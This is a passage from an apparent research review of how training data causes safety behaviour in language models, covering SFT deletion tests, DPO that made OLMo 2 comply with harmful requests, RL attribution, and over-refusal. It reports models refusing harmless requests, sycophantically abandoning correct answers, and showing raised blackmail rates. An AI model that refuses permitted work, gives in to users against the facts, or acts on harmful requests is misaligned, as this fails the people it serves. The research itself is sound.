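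A swap, like the rewriting tested by Luo and colleagues, adds a reply as well as removing one, and here too deletion alone had little effect. The OLMo replies must therefore have counteracted the traits. Gemini's replies about dates were enough to teach date confusion, but its other replies could also teach it. An investigator who tested only by deletion would wrongly conclude that the 734 examples did not contribute to the confusion.

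Google DeepMind argues that attribution by removal works for a behavior that depends on a few examples, but not for one that any large enough subset can produce. If 1,000 examples in a dataset encourage a persona and any 100 of them are enough to produce it, the persona disappears only after more than 900 are deleted. Deleting any single example has no effect, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, even though together they are the entire cause.

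The Gemini results also count against the simplest version of the persona account. If fine-tuning had only selected a "Gemini" persona, the three traits should have risen and fallen together, but they responded differently to changes in the prompts and the teacher. The team could not tell whether the traits persisted after the deletion because of a persona or because milder examples of the same behavior remained in the data.

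Blackmail was also sensitive to changes with no obvious connection to it. For example, using Gemini's replies for 89 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix raised the rate of blackmail, although these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. Gemini or OLMo had refused on each of them. Changing how a model refuses can evidently affect unrelated behavior, and a retraining test that measures only refusal would miss this.

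### How much of a model's safety behavior comes from SFT?

All of these experiments look for causes in SFT data, which would be the wrong place if a later stage, such as reinforcement learning, were responsible. For Gemini, later stages mostly aren't responsible. Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models. The results were very similar on most safety tests, including how often the models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely.

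The comparison leaves pretraining in place, so it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. The team also warns against extending the finding to other model families, and OLMo 3's safety scores support that caution. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rises only from 65.8 after SFT to 70.7 at the end of training. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 after SFT and 68.8 in its first release, but a later version with much longer reinforcement learning reached 83.6. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own replies, so there is no fixed set of refusals to score or delete.

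### Why deletion worked on OLMo 3 and not on OLMo 2

Like Luo and colleagues, Rosser and Lee deleted flagged examples, retrained a model with 7 billion parameters and measured refusal, but the two experiments differed in nearly everything else.

| | OLMo 3 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 25,000 | 64,000 |
| Examples deleted | 10% or 25% | 2.5% |
| Safety prompts in the data (estimated) | About 1,000 | About 6,100 |
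| Method of selection | Probe and judge worked best | EK-FAC |
| Training method | LoRA adapter | Apparently all parameters |
| Replies in the data | With a chain of thought | Mostly without |
| Measure of refusal | 100 questions, scored for refusing and redirecting | Standard sets of harmful prompts |

The share removed is the most likely explanation. OLMo 3's SFT data contains 89,642 prompts from three safety datasets, about 4% of the total, which implies roughly 1,000 in a sample of 25,000. Many of these prompts receive an ordinary answer. Of the 10,000 OLMo prompts that Google DeepMind used, only 210 had a refusal as the Gemini or OLMo reply, so the sample of 25,000 probably contained about 500 refusals. A good selection method that deleted 2,500 examples could remove all of these refusals and about 2,000 other examples.

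OLMo2-7B's training data came from Tülu 3, which has about 939,000 examples according to Ai2's *tulu 3 datasets* page. OLMo 3 reused its safety prompts from Tülu 3, so the same 89,642 prompts make up nearly 10% of Tülu 3, which would be about 6,100 of the 64,000 examples. If around half of those were refusals, there were about 3,000 refusals. Luo and colleagues deleted 1,600 examples, so even if every one was a refusal, nearly half of the refusals would have remained. These figures are rough, but the difference between the two experiments is too large for small errors to matter.

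The refusals left in the training data may have been enough for the model to keep refusing. Habibi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even small amounts of safety data can strongly affect how a model refuses. The emergent misalignment test is consistent with this, since the model still gave misaligned replies 12% of the time after EK-FAC removed 71% of the risky examples.

The selection method probably contributed too. EK-FAC barely beat random removal on emergent misalignment, where the probe and the judge did well. On OLMo2-7B, it may have selected relatively few refusals of harmful requests. Deleting the supposed proponents left the model slightly safer than deleting random examples did on all five sets of harmful prompts, which is hard to explain if the proponents included most of the refusals.

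The starting models are a less likely cause. OLMo 3's midtraining drew on Tülu 3, so it probably included refusals already. That should have made refusal harder to remove from OLMo 3 than from OLMo 2. It didn't, perhaps partly because midtraining presented these conversations as plain text, without the chat format that SFT uses. The effect of training only an adapter is harder to judge because neither experiment compared the two training methods.

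The measures could also explain some of the difference. A model that still declines harmful requests but stops suggesting alternatives would score lower on the questions about refusing and redirecting, but its score on a standard set of harmful prompts might not change.

To test why the results conflict, researchers could retrain OLMo2-7B after removing increasing shares of its safety data, up to all of it, selecting the examples with EK-FAC in one set of runs and a probe in another. If the model kept refusing until nearly all the refusal examples were removed, the share removed would explain the conflict. If refusal fell after far fewer removals with the probe than with EK-FAC, the selection method would be the better explanation.

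The OLMo 3 experiment also needs a comparison with deleting the three named datasets that the safety prompts come from, which a developer could do without scoring any examples. If that lowered refusal as much as filtering with the probe did, the experiment would show only that the probe can recognize refusals, not that it can identify which of them led the model to refuse a particular request.

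## Lost refusals after preference training of OLMo 2

After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied with them. The missing reply here is the refusal, and the investigator has to find the preference pairs that removed it. Nobody planted the behavior. The Allen Institute published the preference pairs and the model from before and after DPO, so outside researchers could edit the pairs and repeat that stage of training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

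The prompts that triggered the behavior combined a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 of them from a collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 replies to each, and had GPT-5-mini score the replies for harm. DPO sharply raised the share of harmful replies, but only when the instruction was present. On one prompt, the DPO model complied with the harmful request 95% of the time when the instruction was included and never when it was left out. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

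### The contrast inside a preference pair

For a preference pair, let x be the prompt, y⁺ the accepted reply and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a reply during training, and π₀ the probability that it gave before DPO began. The DPO loss on the pair is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the update. Since π₀ stays fixed, training moves the parameters along

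−∇L = β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket contains the same kind of subtraction as contrastive influence, with the rejected reply as the foil. A pair that accepts a harmful answer and rejects a refusal therefore pushes the probability of the answer up and that of the refusal down. Every pair starts with the same weight, β/2, which shrinks as the gap between its replies widens.

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. For example, the accepted reply's log-probability might fall from −20 to −25 during training while the rejected reply's falls from −22 to −40. The gap grows from 2 to 15, as intended, but the accepted reply becomes about 150 times less likely, and other replies gain the lost probability.

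Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this effect can make a model refuse much less often. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals. When training made the rejected refusal less likely, the similar accepted refusal became less likely too, and probability moved to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar replies, as measured by the model's activations, raised the refusal rate. An investigator therefore can't assume that a pair with an accepted refusal taught the model to refuse.

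### Matching pairs to a change in behavior

Xiao and Aranguri compare what DPO changed in the model's replies with what each pair rewards. For a prompt p, let r₁ be the DPO model's reply and r₀ the SFT model's reply. The SFT model reads both replies, and a(p, r) is its average activation on a reply r. The behavior vector is the new reply minus the old one:

b(p) = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

The vector for a preference pair is the accepted reply minus the rejected one:

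d = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

If v is the average behavior vector over many prompts, the pair's score is the cosine similarity

s = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

which ranges from −1 to 1. A pair scores highly if going from its rejected reply to its accepted one changes the activations in the same direction as going from a refusal to a harmful answer.

To build v, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew a harmful reply only from the DPO model and only with the extra instruction. When they added v to the SFT model's activations during generation, the model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when the instruction was present. This is good evidence that v represents the behavior, though it doesn't show which training data caused the behavior.

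Scores ran from 0.59 to −0.63. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply complied with a request for crude, mocking or sexual writing about real people or fictional characters, and the rejected reply declined. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply declined and the rejected reply complied, but some of the requests were fairly harmless, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The score evidently measures compliance versus refusal more than harm.

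### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

The DPO dataset has about 378,000 pairs. For each test, Xiao and Aranguri edited the dataset and retrained from the SFT model. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
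| Drop every pair with a reply from four chosen source models | 84% |

The removal result is the strongest evidence that the ranking found a cause, because the removed pairs were only 8% of the data and removing them added no new data. The researchers also removed equal numbers of pairs at random as a baseline.

Label swapping resembles the rewriting of replies discussed earlier, but it tests the ranking more fairly because it adds no new reply. It reverses the pair's vector, so a score of 0.59 becomes −0.59. At the start of training it also exactly reverses the pair's gradient, so by a first-order estimate it should have twice the effect of removing the pair. The actual effect was only about a quarter larger than that of removal, which is unsurprising because no reduction can exceed 100%.

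Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many labels were wrong. The Allen Institute made the dataset by collecting replies from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded reply became the accepted one, and a random reply from the rest became the rejected one. If the grader gave credit for following instructions about length or tone, a harmful reply that followed them could outscore a refusal, which may be how the labels went wrong. This would also explain why the model learned to comply only when such instructions were present, but the retraining tests don't establish this explanation.

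The 84% reduction is harder to compare with the others. For each of four rankings, the researchers found the four source models with the largest share of their accepted replies among the top 3,000 pairs. Each ranking produced a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its highest similarity to any one of the 150 behavior vectors, so 84% is the best of four attempts. Dropping four models also removes far more data. If all 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, would contain a reply from at least one of the four. Dropping whole models may be a good practical fix, but it provides less evidence about which pairs were responsible.

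### Rival methods, costs and false refusals

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two replies. The other adapted LESS, the gradient method mentioned earlier, by comparing each pair's DPO gradient with the gradients of 150 pairs in which a harmful reply is preferred to a harmless one. The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods both did better at the smallest removal size. An investigator who wants a short list of pairs to read might therefore prefer one of them.

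Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the language-model judge cost $500. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 replies from each of two models to 8,000 requests, with and without the extra instruction. They scored all 3.2 million replies with GPT-5-mini, about four times as many as the judge scored in the dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not, so it may well have been the cheapest method overall for a single behavior.

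Removing the pairs and swapping them both made false refusals slightly more common, as Xiao and Aranguri report in an appendix, although they write in the main text that removal did not hurt performance on XSTest. Some increase makes sense, because both changes weaken the training to comply but leave in place pairs that reward refusing harmless requests. Swapping also slightly lowered the GSM8K score, while removal had no noticeable effect on it.

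### Pairs that taught refusal while the model learned to comply

The researchers also looked for changes without choosing a behavior in advance. They computed a behavior vector for each prompt in a random sample of user prompts, compared it with the vectors of randomly chosen preference pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. In one group, the accepted responses in the matching pairs complied and the rejected ones refused, as expected. The reverse was true in the other group, so those pairs should have taught the model to refuse such requests instead of answering them.

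OLMo 2 refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, even though the dataset contained many accepted refusals. Someone who audited the dataset by searching for those refusals might have expected DPO to make the model safer. The simplest explanation for the lost refusals is that the pairs favoring compliance outweighed the pairs favoring refusal. In influence-function terms, the pairs favoring refusal would then be opponents of the harmful behavior, and the model would have complied even more without them. Removing them and retraining would test this.

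The effect that Razin and colleagues described is a less likely explanation for these pairs, because it is strongest when the two replies are alike, and here one refuses and the other complies. But pairs of two refusals elsewhere in the dataset could have contributed. The probe would probably miss them, because the difference between two refusals may not point toward compliance even if training on the pair lowers the probability of refusing. Such pairs might account for some of the harmful behavior that remained after 30,000 pairs were removed.

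### A behavior the probe could not trace

The same approach failed on another change that DPO caused. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. They ranked the pairs in Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference dataset, and removed up to 60,000 of them, but the rate did not fall.

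Their method differed only in taking the activations for the new reply from the DPO model instead of the SFT model, so their behavior vector also reflects changes in how the model represents text. But other results suggest there was no small set of pairs to find. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Training on a random 75,000 pairs produced the full effect.

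The cause seems to be a difference between the models that wrote the replies. In nearly half of Dolci, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in to users 22.5 times less often, wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while reversing all their labels produced 0.6%. SFT on the accepted replies alone gave less than half of DPO's increase, so the rejected replies mattered too, and a method based only on what a model learned to imitate would miss their contribution.

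### Forecasting lost refusals before training

The behavior vector compares replies from before and after DPO, so an investigator can use it only after DPO has already changed the model for the worse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict from the preference pairs which behaviors DPO will strengthen or suppress. Goodfire calls this method predictive data debugging. The main tests used Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through SFT but not DPO.

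The method uses SAE features, the separate signals an SAE splits a model's activations into. It groups features that tend to be active together, such as those for refusal wording. It also groups pairs whose replies involve similar features, regardless of which reply was accepted. Within each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the accepted reply, −1 if it is active only in the rejected reply, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a group of features is the average of these values. For example, if three of four refusal features are active only in the rejected reply and the fourth is active in both, the score is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.75. The forecast for a group of pairs is its average score minus the average for all other pairs, which removes general tendencies, such as accepted replies being longer and activating more features.

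After training the model with DPO, Bhalla and colleagues compared the forecasts with the actual changes in its replies. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation across feature groups (R² = 0.9). A version that forecasts changes for a particular kind of prompt explained 58%. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so DPO had little chance to change the replies to them. The test used prompts from Dolci itself and covered features of all kinds, so the 90% figure does not show how well the method would predict refusals of unfamiliar requests.

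It did correctly forecast a loss of refusals. Dolci contains many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt sets a harmful request in a fictional world without ethics, and the accepted reply complies while the rejected one refuses. DPO made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

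The researchers then tried several ways to prevent the loss. Removing pairs can only stop the model from learning their lesson. Reward shaping can go further by changing the reward r that DPO implicitly assigns to a reply:

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the reply shows some property and λ sets the size of the correction. A negative λ rewards the property instead, so it can strengthen refusals beyond what the data would teach. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing false refusals.

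Filtering out the pairs a behavior was traced to did not always remove the behavior. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Dolci, describes a group of pairs that reward a crude genre of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, over replies that politely decline to write it. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out pairs of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, whose effect DPO may have amplified. Ai2 says the method also traced only part of the lost refusals problem to individual pairs.

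The forecast also depends on differences that are visible in the replies. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci outside a small group about physics, and little change in general sycophancy after DPO. Blank and colleagues found a large increase using the same dataset. They used a different model and test, so the results don't contradict each other, but a search for sycophantic replies would have found little in the pairs they describe.

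### Refusals trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of refusals to score or delete, because the model writes the replies during training. A reward function scores these replies, training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and each update changes what the model writes next. The investigator also has no fixed reply to use as a target, since the reward may be high for a refusal in any wording.

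A classifier can solve the second problem. Let R(y) be 1 if a reply refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of refusing prompt x, and its gradient, are

P(refuse | x) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y)

∇P = E[(R(y) − c) ∇log π(y|x)]

where E is the average over replies sampled from the model and c is any constant. If six of ten sampled replies refuse and c is 0.6, each refusal has a weight of 0.4 and each other reply a weight of −0.6. The target is then the chance of refusing at all, not the chance of using a particular phrase.

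Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, used a target of this form but replaced R(y) − c with an estimate of how far each reply's reward exceeded expectations. They scored each training reply by how well its gradient matched the target's. In one test, they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model, to write less toxic text, and in each round discarded the replies with negative scores, about half of the total. The filtered training overtook ordinary training in less than half as many rounds and cut the running time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also reports that filtering a language model's replies by attribution made training more efficient.

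Hu and colleagues measured each reply's effect only within the round that used it, and they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how the final model would differ if one training sample had been left out, including the effect on the data the model generates later. It checks the estimates by retraining on two simulated robot tasks over two rounds. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Ignoring the effect on later data made almost no difference. The estimates are better than TracIn's, but correlations this low would be a weak basis for blaming particular replies for a refusal.

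Faster training doesn't show that a method can find the cause of a behavior, and the best test of whether methods can do this gave discouraging results. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small Qwen model to respond to one nonsense word with another. After a short SFT stage, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to some replies that contained the second word. In earlier runs with nearly the same setup, removing the rewarded replies and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect. The behavior therefore had a cause that a good method should be able to find.

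Gradient methods mostly identified the training steps in which the model learned anything at all. About 40% of their top-ranked replies were among those rewarded, compared with 9% expected by chance, but ranking by the size of the gradient, without reference to any behavior, worked about as well. Within those steps the methods could do no better than chance, because every reply in a step shared one gradient. When Nautiyal scored replies individually, the results changed from one training run to another, and in one case they changed when the same model generated a new sample of replies.

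In all three runs, the gradient for the nonsense word alone pointed in the same direction as a target built from the places where the word occurred in real replies. Over a whole reply, the other tokens masked this signal. An investigator studying a refusal might therefore get better results by scoring only the few tokens where the model commits to refusing, although these are much harder to locate than a planted word, especially when the decision develops in the chain of thought.

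## Refusals of harmless requests and the training wording behind them

A false refusal, also called over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The cause may be a few words that many training examples share. This raises a problem similar to the one in Nautiyal's experiment, where the other tokens in a reply masked the signal of a planted word. Two 2026 studies looked for such shared words, one in the harmful prompts that models learn to refuse and the other in the refusals themselves. Both changed the wording and retrained models.

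### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used five sets of these prompts in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*.

| Set | Harmless prompts | Who or what wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4, starting from dangerous-sounding words, with human review |
| CoCoNot | 379 | GPT-4, starting from handwritten examples |
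| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,319 | The language model Mixtral 8×7B |
| PHTest | 3,269 | AutoDAN, an automatic prompt generator |

False refusal rates vary widely between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for the Indian model Airavata, which also complied with 11.7% of harmful prompts. The rates of false refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so false refusals are not just a by-product of reliably refusing harmful requests. Some seem to depend on single words. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to help plan a website about freedom of speech that would feature "debatable content".

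Newer models rarely refuse the prompts in the older sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models, describes those sets as close to saturated. Wording can still greatly affect how often a model refuses. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models chose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and in 1% when the sure option did.

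Those refusals came from a safety filter, which gave no reason, so the model's own training data may not explain them. Anthropic acknowledges that the separate classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless uses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, counts a provider's content filtering as refusal, so its rates can include refusals by both the model and the filter. An investigator should find out whether the model or the filter refused before searching the model's training data.

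### Harmless words in harmful prompts

A harmful training prompt usually also contains harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". Fine-tuning pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse when a prompt contains the harmless part. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal trigger" for the wording left after the harmful part is removed.

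To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep only those. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became a trigger about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

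GPT-4o then wrote three paraphrases of each trigger, each looser than the last. For the filing cabinet trigger, the first changes only the phrasing. The second drops "legally". The third, "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment", no longer mentions a cabinet.

The main model was an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, modified to refuse very little. The table shows how often it refused the triggers and their paraphrases, measured by searching its responses for refusal phrases. In the mixed run, refusal examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and harmless examples 0.8.

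| Prompt | Before training | Refusal data only | Harmless data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| First paraphrase | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Second paraphrase | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Third paraphrase | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The run with only refusal data is little help in identifying triggers, because the model refused almost everything. In the mixed run, the refusal rate fell by 26 percentage points as the wording moved away from the training prompts, which suggests that closeness to those prompts matters. The drop can't be traced to particular words, because the looser paraphrases also differ in detail and meaning. The trigger wording also didn't all come from the harmful prompt, because GPT-4o added "legally and securely".

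Results on Llama 2, which was fine-tuned in a slightly different way, support the same conclusion more weakly. In the mixed run, it refused 66.94% of the triggers and 31.73% of the third paraphrases. It had refused 22.18% and 3.21% of them before training, so about half of the gap between the two rates was already there.

### Similarity as a cause or a result of refusal

Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers' effect in the model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on refusal data alone and gave it harmless requests from Koala, a collection of ordinary user prompts. For each request, they found the most similar triggers by comparing activations at the last token of the prompt. The requests the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the requests it answered were.

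This similarity would appear if the triggers caused the refusals, but it could also be a result of refusing. By the last token of the prompt, the activations may already reflect that the model will refuse. The fine-tuned model refused about 95% of the triggers, so any request it was about to refuse could resemble them at that point, whatever had caused the refusal. Measuring the similarity before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

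Lu and colleagues used a measure that is closer to influence. Let z(x) be the model's scores for the first token of its reply to prompt x. One training step on x, with reply y, changes the log-probabilities for another prompt x′ by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y), with K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

where η is the step size, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If K is large, learning to refuse x also makes the model more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and that it stayed high throughout safety training.

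The researchers then reduced the similarity between the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Before safety training, they trained the model to give different activations to 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the similarity causes refusals. But the extra training also gave the model labeled examples of both kinds of prompt, which could have helped in other ways.

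### Can 248 examples do more than 22,000?

If harmless wording in the refused prompts causes false refusals, training the model to answer harmless prompts with the same wording should reduce them. Xue and colleagues tested this by adding one of two harmless datasets to the refusal data: about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, or 248 examples built from the triggers. The table shows results for Llama 3. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SorryBench contains harmful requests.

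| Measure | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SorryBench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples led to far fewer false refusals, but also to somewhat fewer refusals of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that false refusals fell below the level before training, but their figures for Llama 3 are above that level on all five harmless test sets.

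The trigger explanation does not easily account for the mathematics result. School math problems share little wording with harmful requests, yet the model trained with the general examples refused nearly all of them. That model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything, which makes it a poor baseline. The two datasets differ in size as well as wording.

In a further, more convincing test from the same paper, Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the second and third paraphrases instead of the triggers. The model then refused 54.6% and 60.3% of the Koala requests, respectively, so the third paraphrases were no better than the general examples. The benefit seems to come from closely matching the refused prompts, not from using a small dataset.

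López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar benefit when they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Adding the harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Part of the gain may come from the roughly 5,000 extra harmless examples.

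Adding harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones to safety training doesn't always reduce refusals of harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B, and fell from 72% to 69% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The XSTest prompts resemble dangerous requests in general, but nobody had matched them to the particular requests the models were learning to refuse.

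These results are hard to explain by ranking the examples in a dataset, because a ranking can't include an example that is missing. Answered look-alikes would have negative representer values for refusal, and without them nothing offsets the positive values of the refusal examples. But an influence function can score an example that was never in the data. An investigator could write a harmless counterpart to a refused training prompt, give it a proper answer, and estimate how much adding it would reduce a false refusal. They would still need to retrain the model with the example added to check the estimate.

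### Separating the refusal from the reason

In another run, López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political requests. The model's false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, although most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with politics. Shared wording in the prompts probably doesn't explain all of that increase, so the replies may also have contributed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety replies into a refusal statement, which is the stock sentence that declines the request, and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety prompts. Every run used the same prompts, but the safety replies contained only the statement, only the rationale, or both. The table shows the share of harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest that each model answered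 properly.

| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 55% | 76% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 71% | 47% |

Training on rationales alone gave the fewest false refusals in every model. Rationales cut down to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, still did much better than statements, so length doesn't explain the difference. Naming the requested action in the rationale helped further, raising the share for Llama to 75%, from 63% for rationales that used only phrases like "this kind of behavior".

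The models trained on rationales alone were only slightly less safe. They complied with 3% to 6% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 0% to 3% for those trained on both parts. This difference nearly disappeared when GPT-5.1, rather than a Llama model, graded the replies.

A model trained this way can still refuse a request. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions.

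### What makes the opening sentence harmful?

The position of the refusal statement matters as well as its presence. When Kim and Kim moved it from the beginning of the reply to the end, the Llama model answered 56% of harmless prompts instead of 40%.

A fixed opening statement can make a model refuse harmless requests even if the statement itself isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale in the training data, the Llama model answered 45% of harmless prompts, compared with 65% without the phrase. The phrase was as harmful as a refusal statement for Mistral, but much less harmful for Qwen. The models may have learned to use the fixed opening on any prompt that looked risky, and then continued with the kind of warning that had followed it in training. Searching the data for refusal phrases would not reveal this cause.

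Repetition is part of the problem, since replacing the fixed statement with 15 different wordings raised the share of harmless prompts answered for three of the four models. But they all still answered a smaller share than they did with rationales alone.

The most direct test of wording links the opening sentence to particular words in the prompt. Kim and Kim started with the rationale-only data and chose five risky words. They did one run for each word, adding a refusal statement only to the replies whose prompts contained that word, about 51 of the 256. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts for each of the five words. The table gives the share of prompts that the Llama model answered, and the last column averages the four runs that paired the statement with a different word.

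| Word in the prompt | No statements | Statement added for this word | Statement added for another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42.0% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Kim and Kim conclude that each statement mainly affected prompts with its own word. "Money" is an exception, because its answer rate fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word had the statement. Attaching the statement to "money" itself lowered the rate by only six more points, or three of the 50 prompts. The overall pattern is still strong. In all four models, the answer rate for each word was lowest, or tied for lowest, in the run that attached the statement to that word. Chance would almost never produce this result in all 20 comparisons.

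This is unusually clean evidence about the cause of a false refusal, because the only change was one sentence in about 4% of the training examples. The prompts and rationales stayed the same.

### Giving parts of examples their own scores

A score for a whole example can hide the effect of such a sentence. The gradient of an example's loss is a sum over its tokens, so its influence is also a sum. If τₜ(z) is the contribution of token t in example z, the influence of a phrase S that occurs in many examples is

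I(S) = Σ_z Σ_{t in S} τₜ(z)

Suppose 200 refusals begin with the same sentence. In each, that sentence adds 3 to the example's influence on a false refusal and the rest of the reply subtracts 2, so the example scores 1. An unusual refusal of a request about balloons scores 10 and ranks first. With these invented numbers, deleting the balloon example would reduce the total influence by 10, deleting the other 200 would reduce it by 200, and cutting only their opening sentence would reduce it by 600. The most useful change would therefore be to cut that sentence from the 200 refusals, even though none of them would rank near the top.

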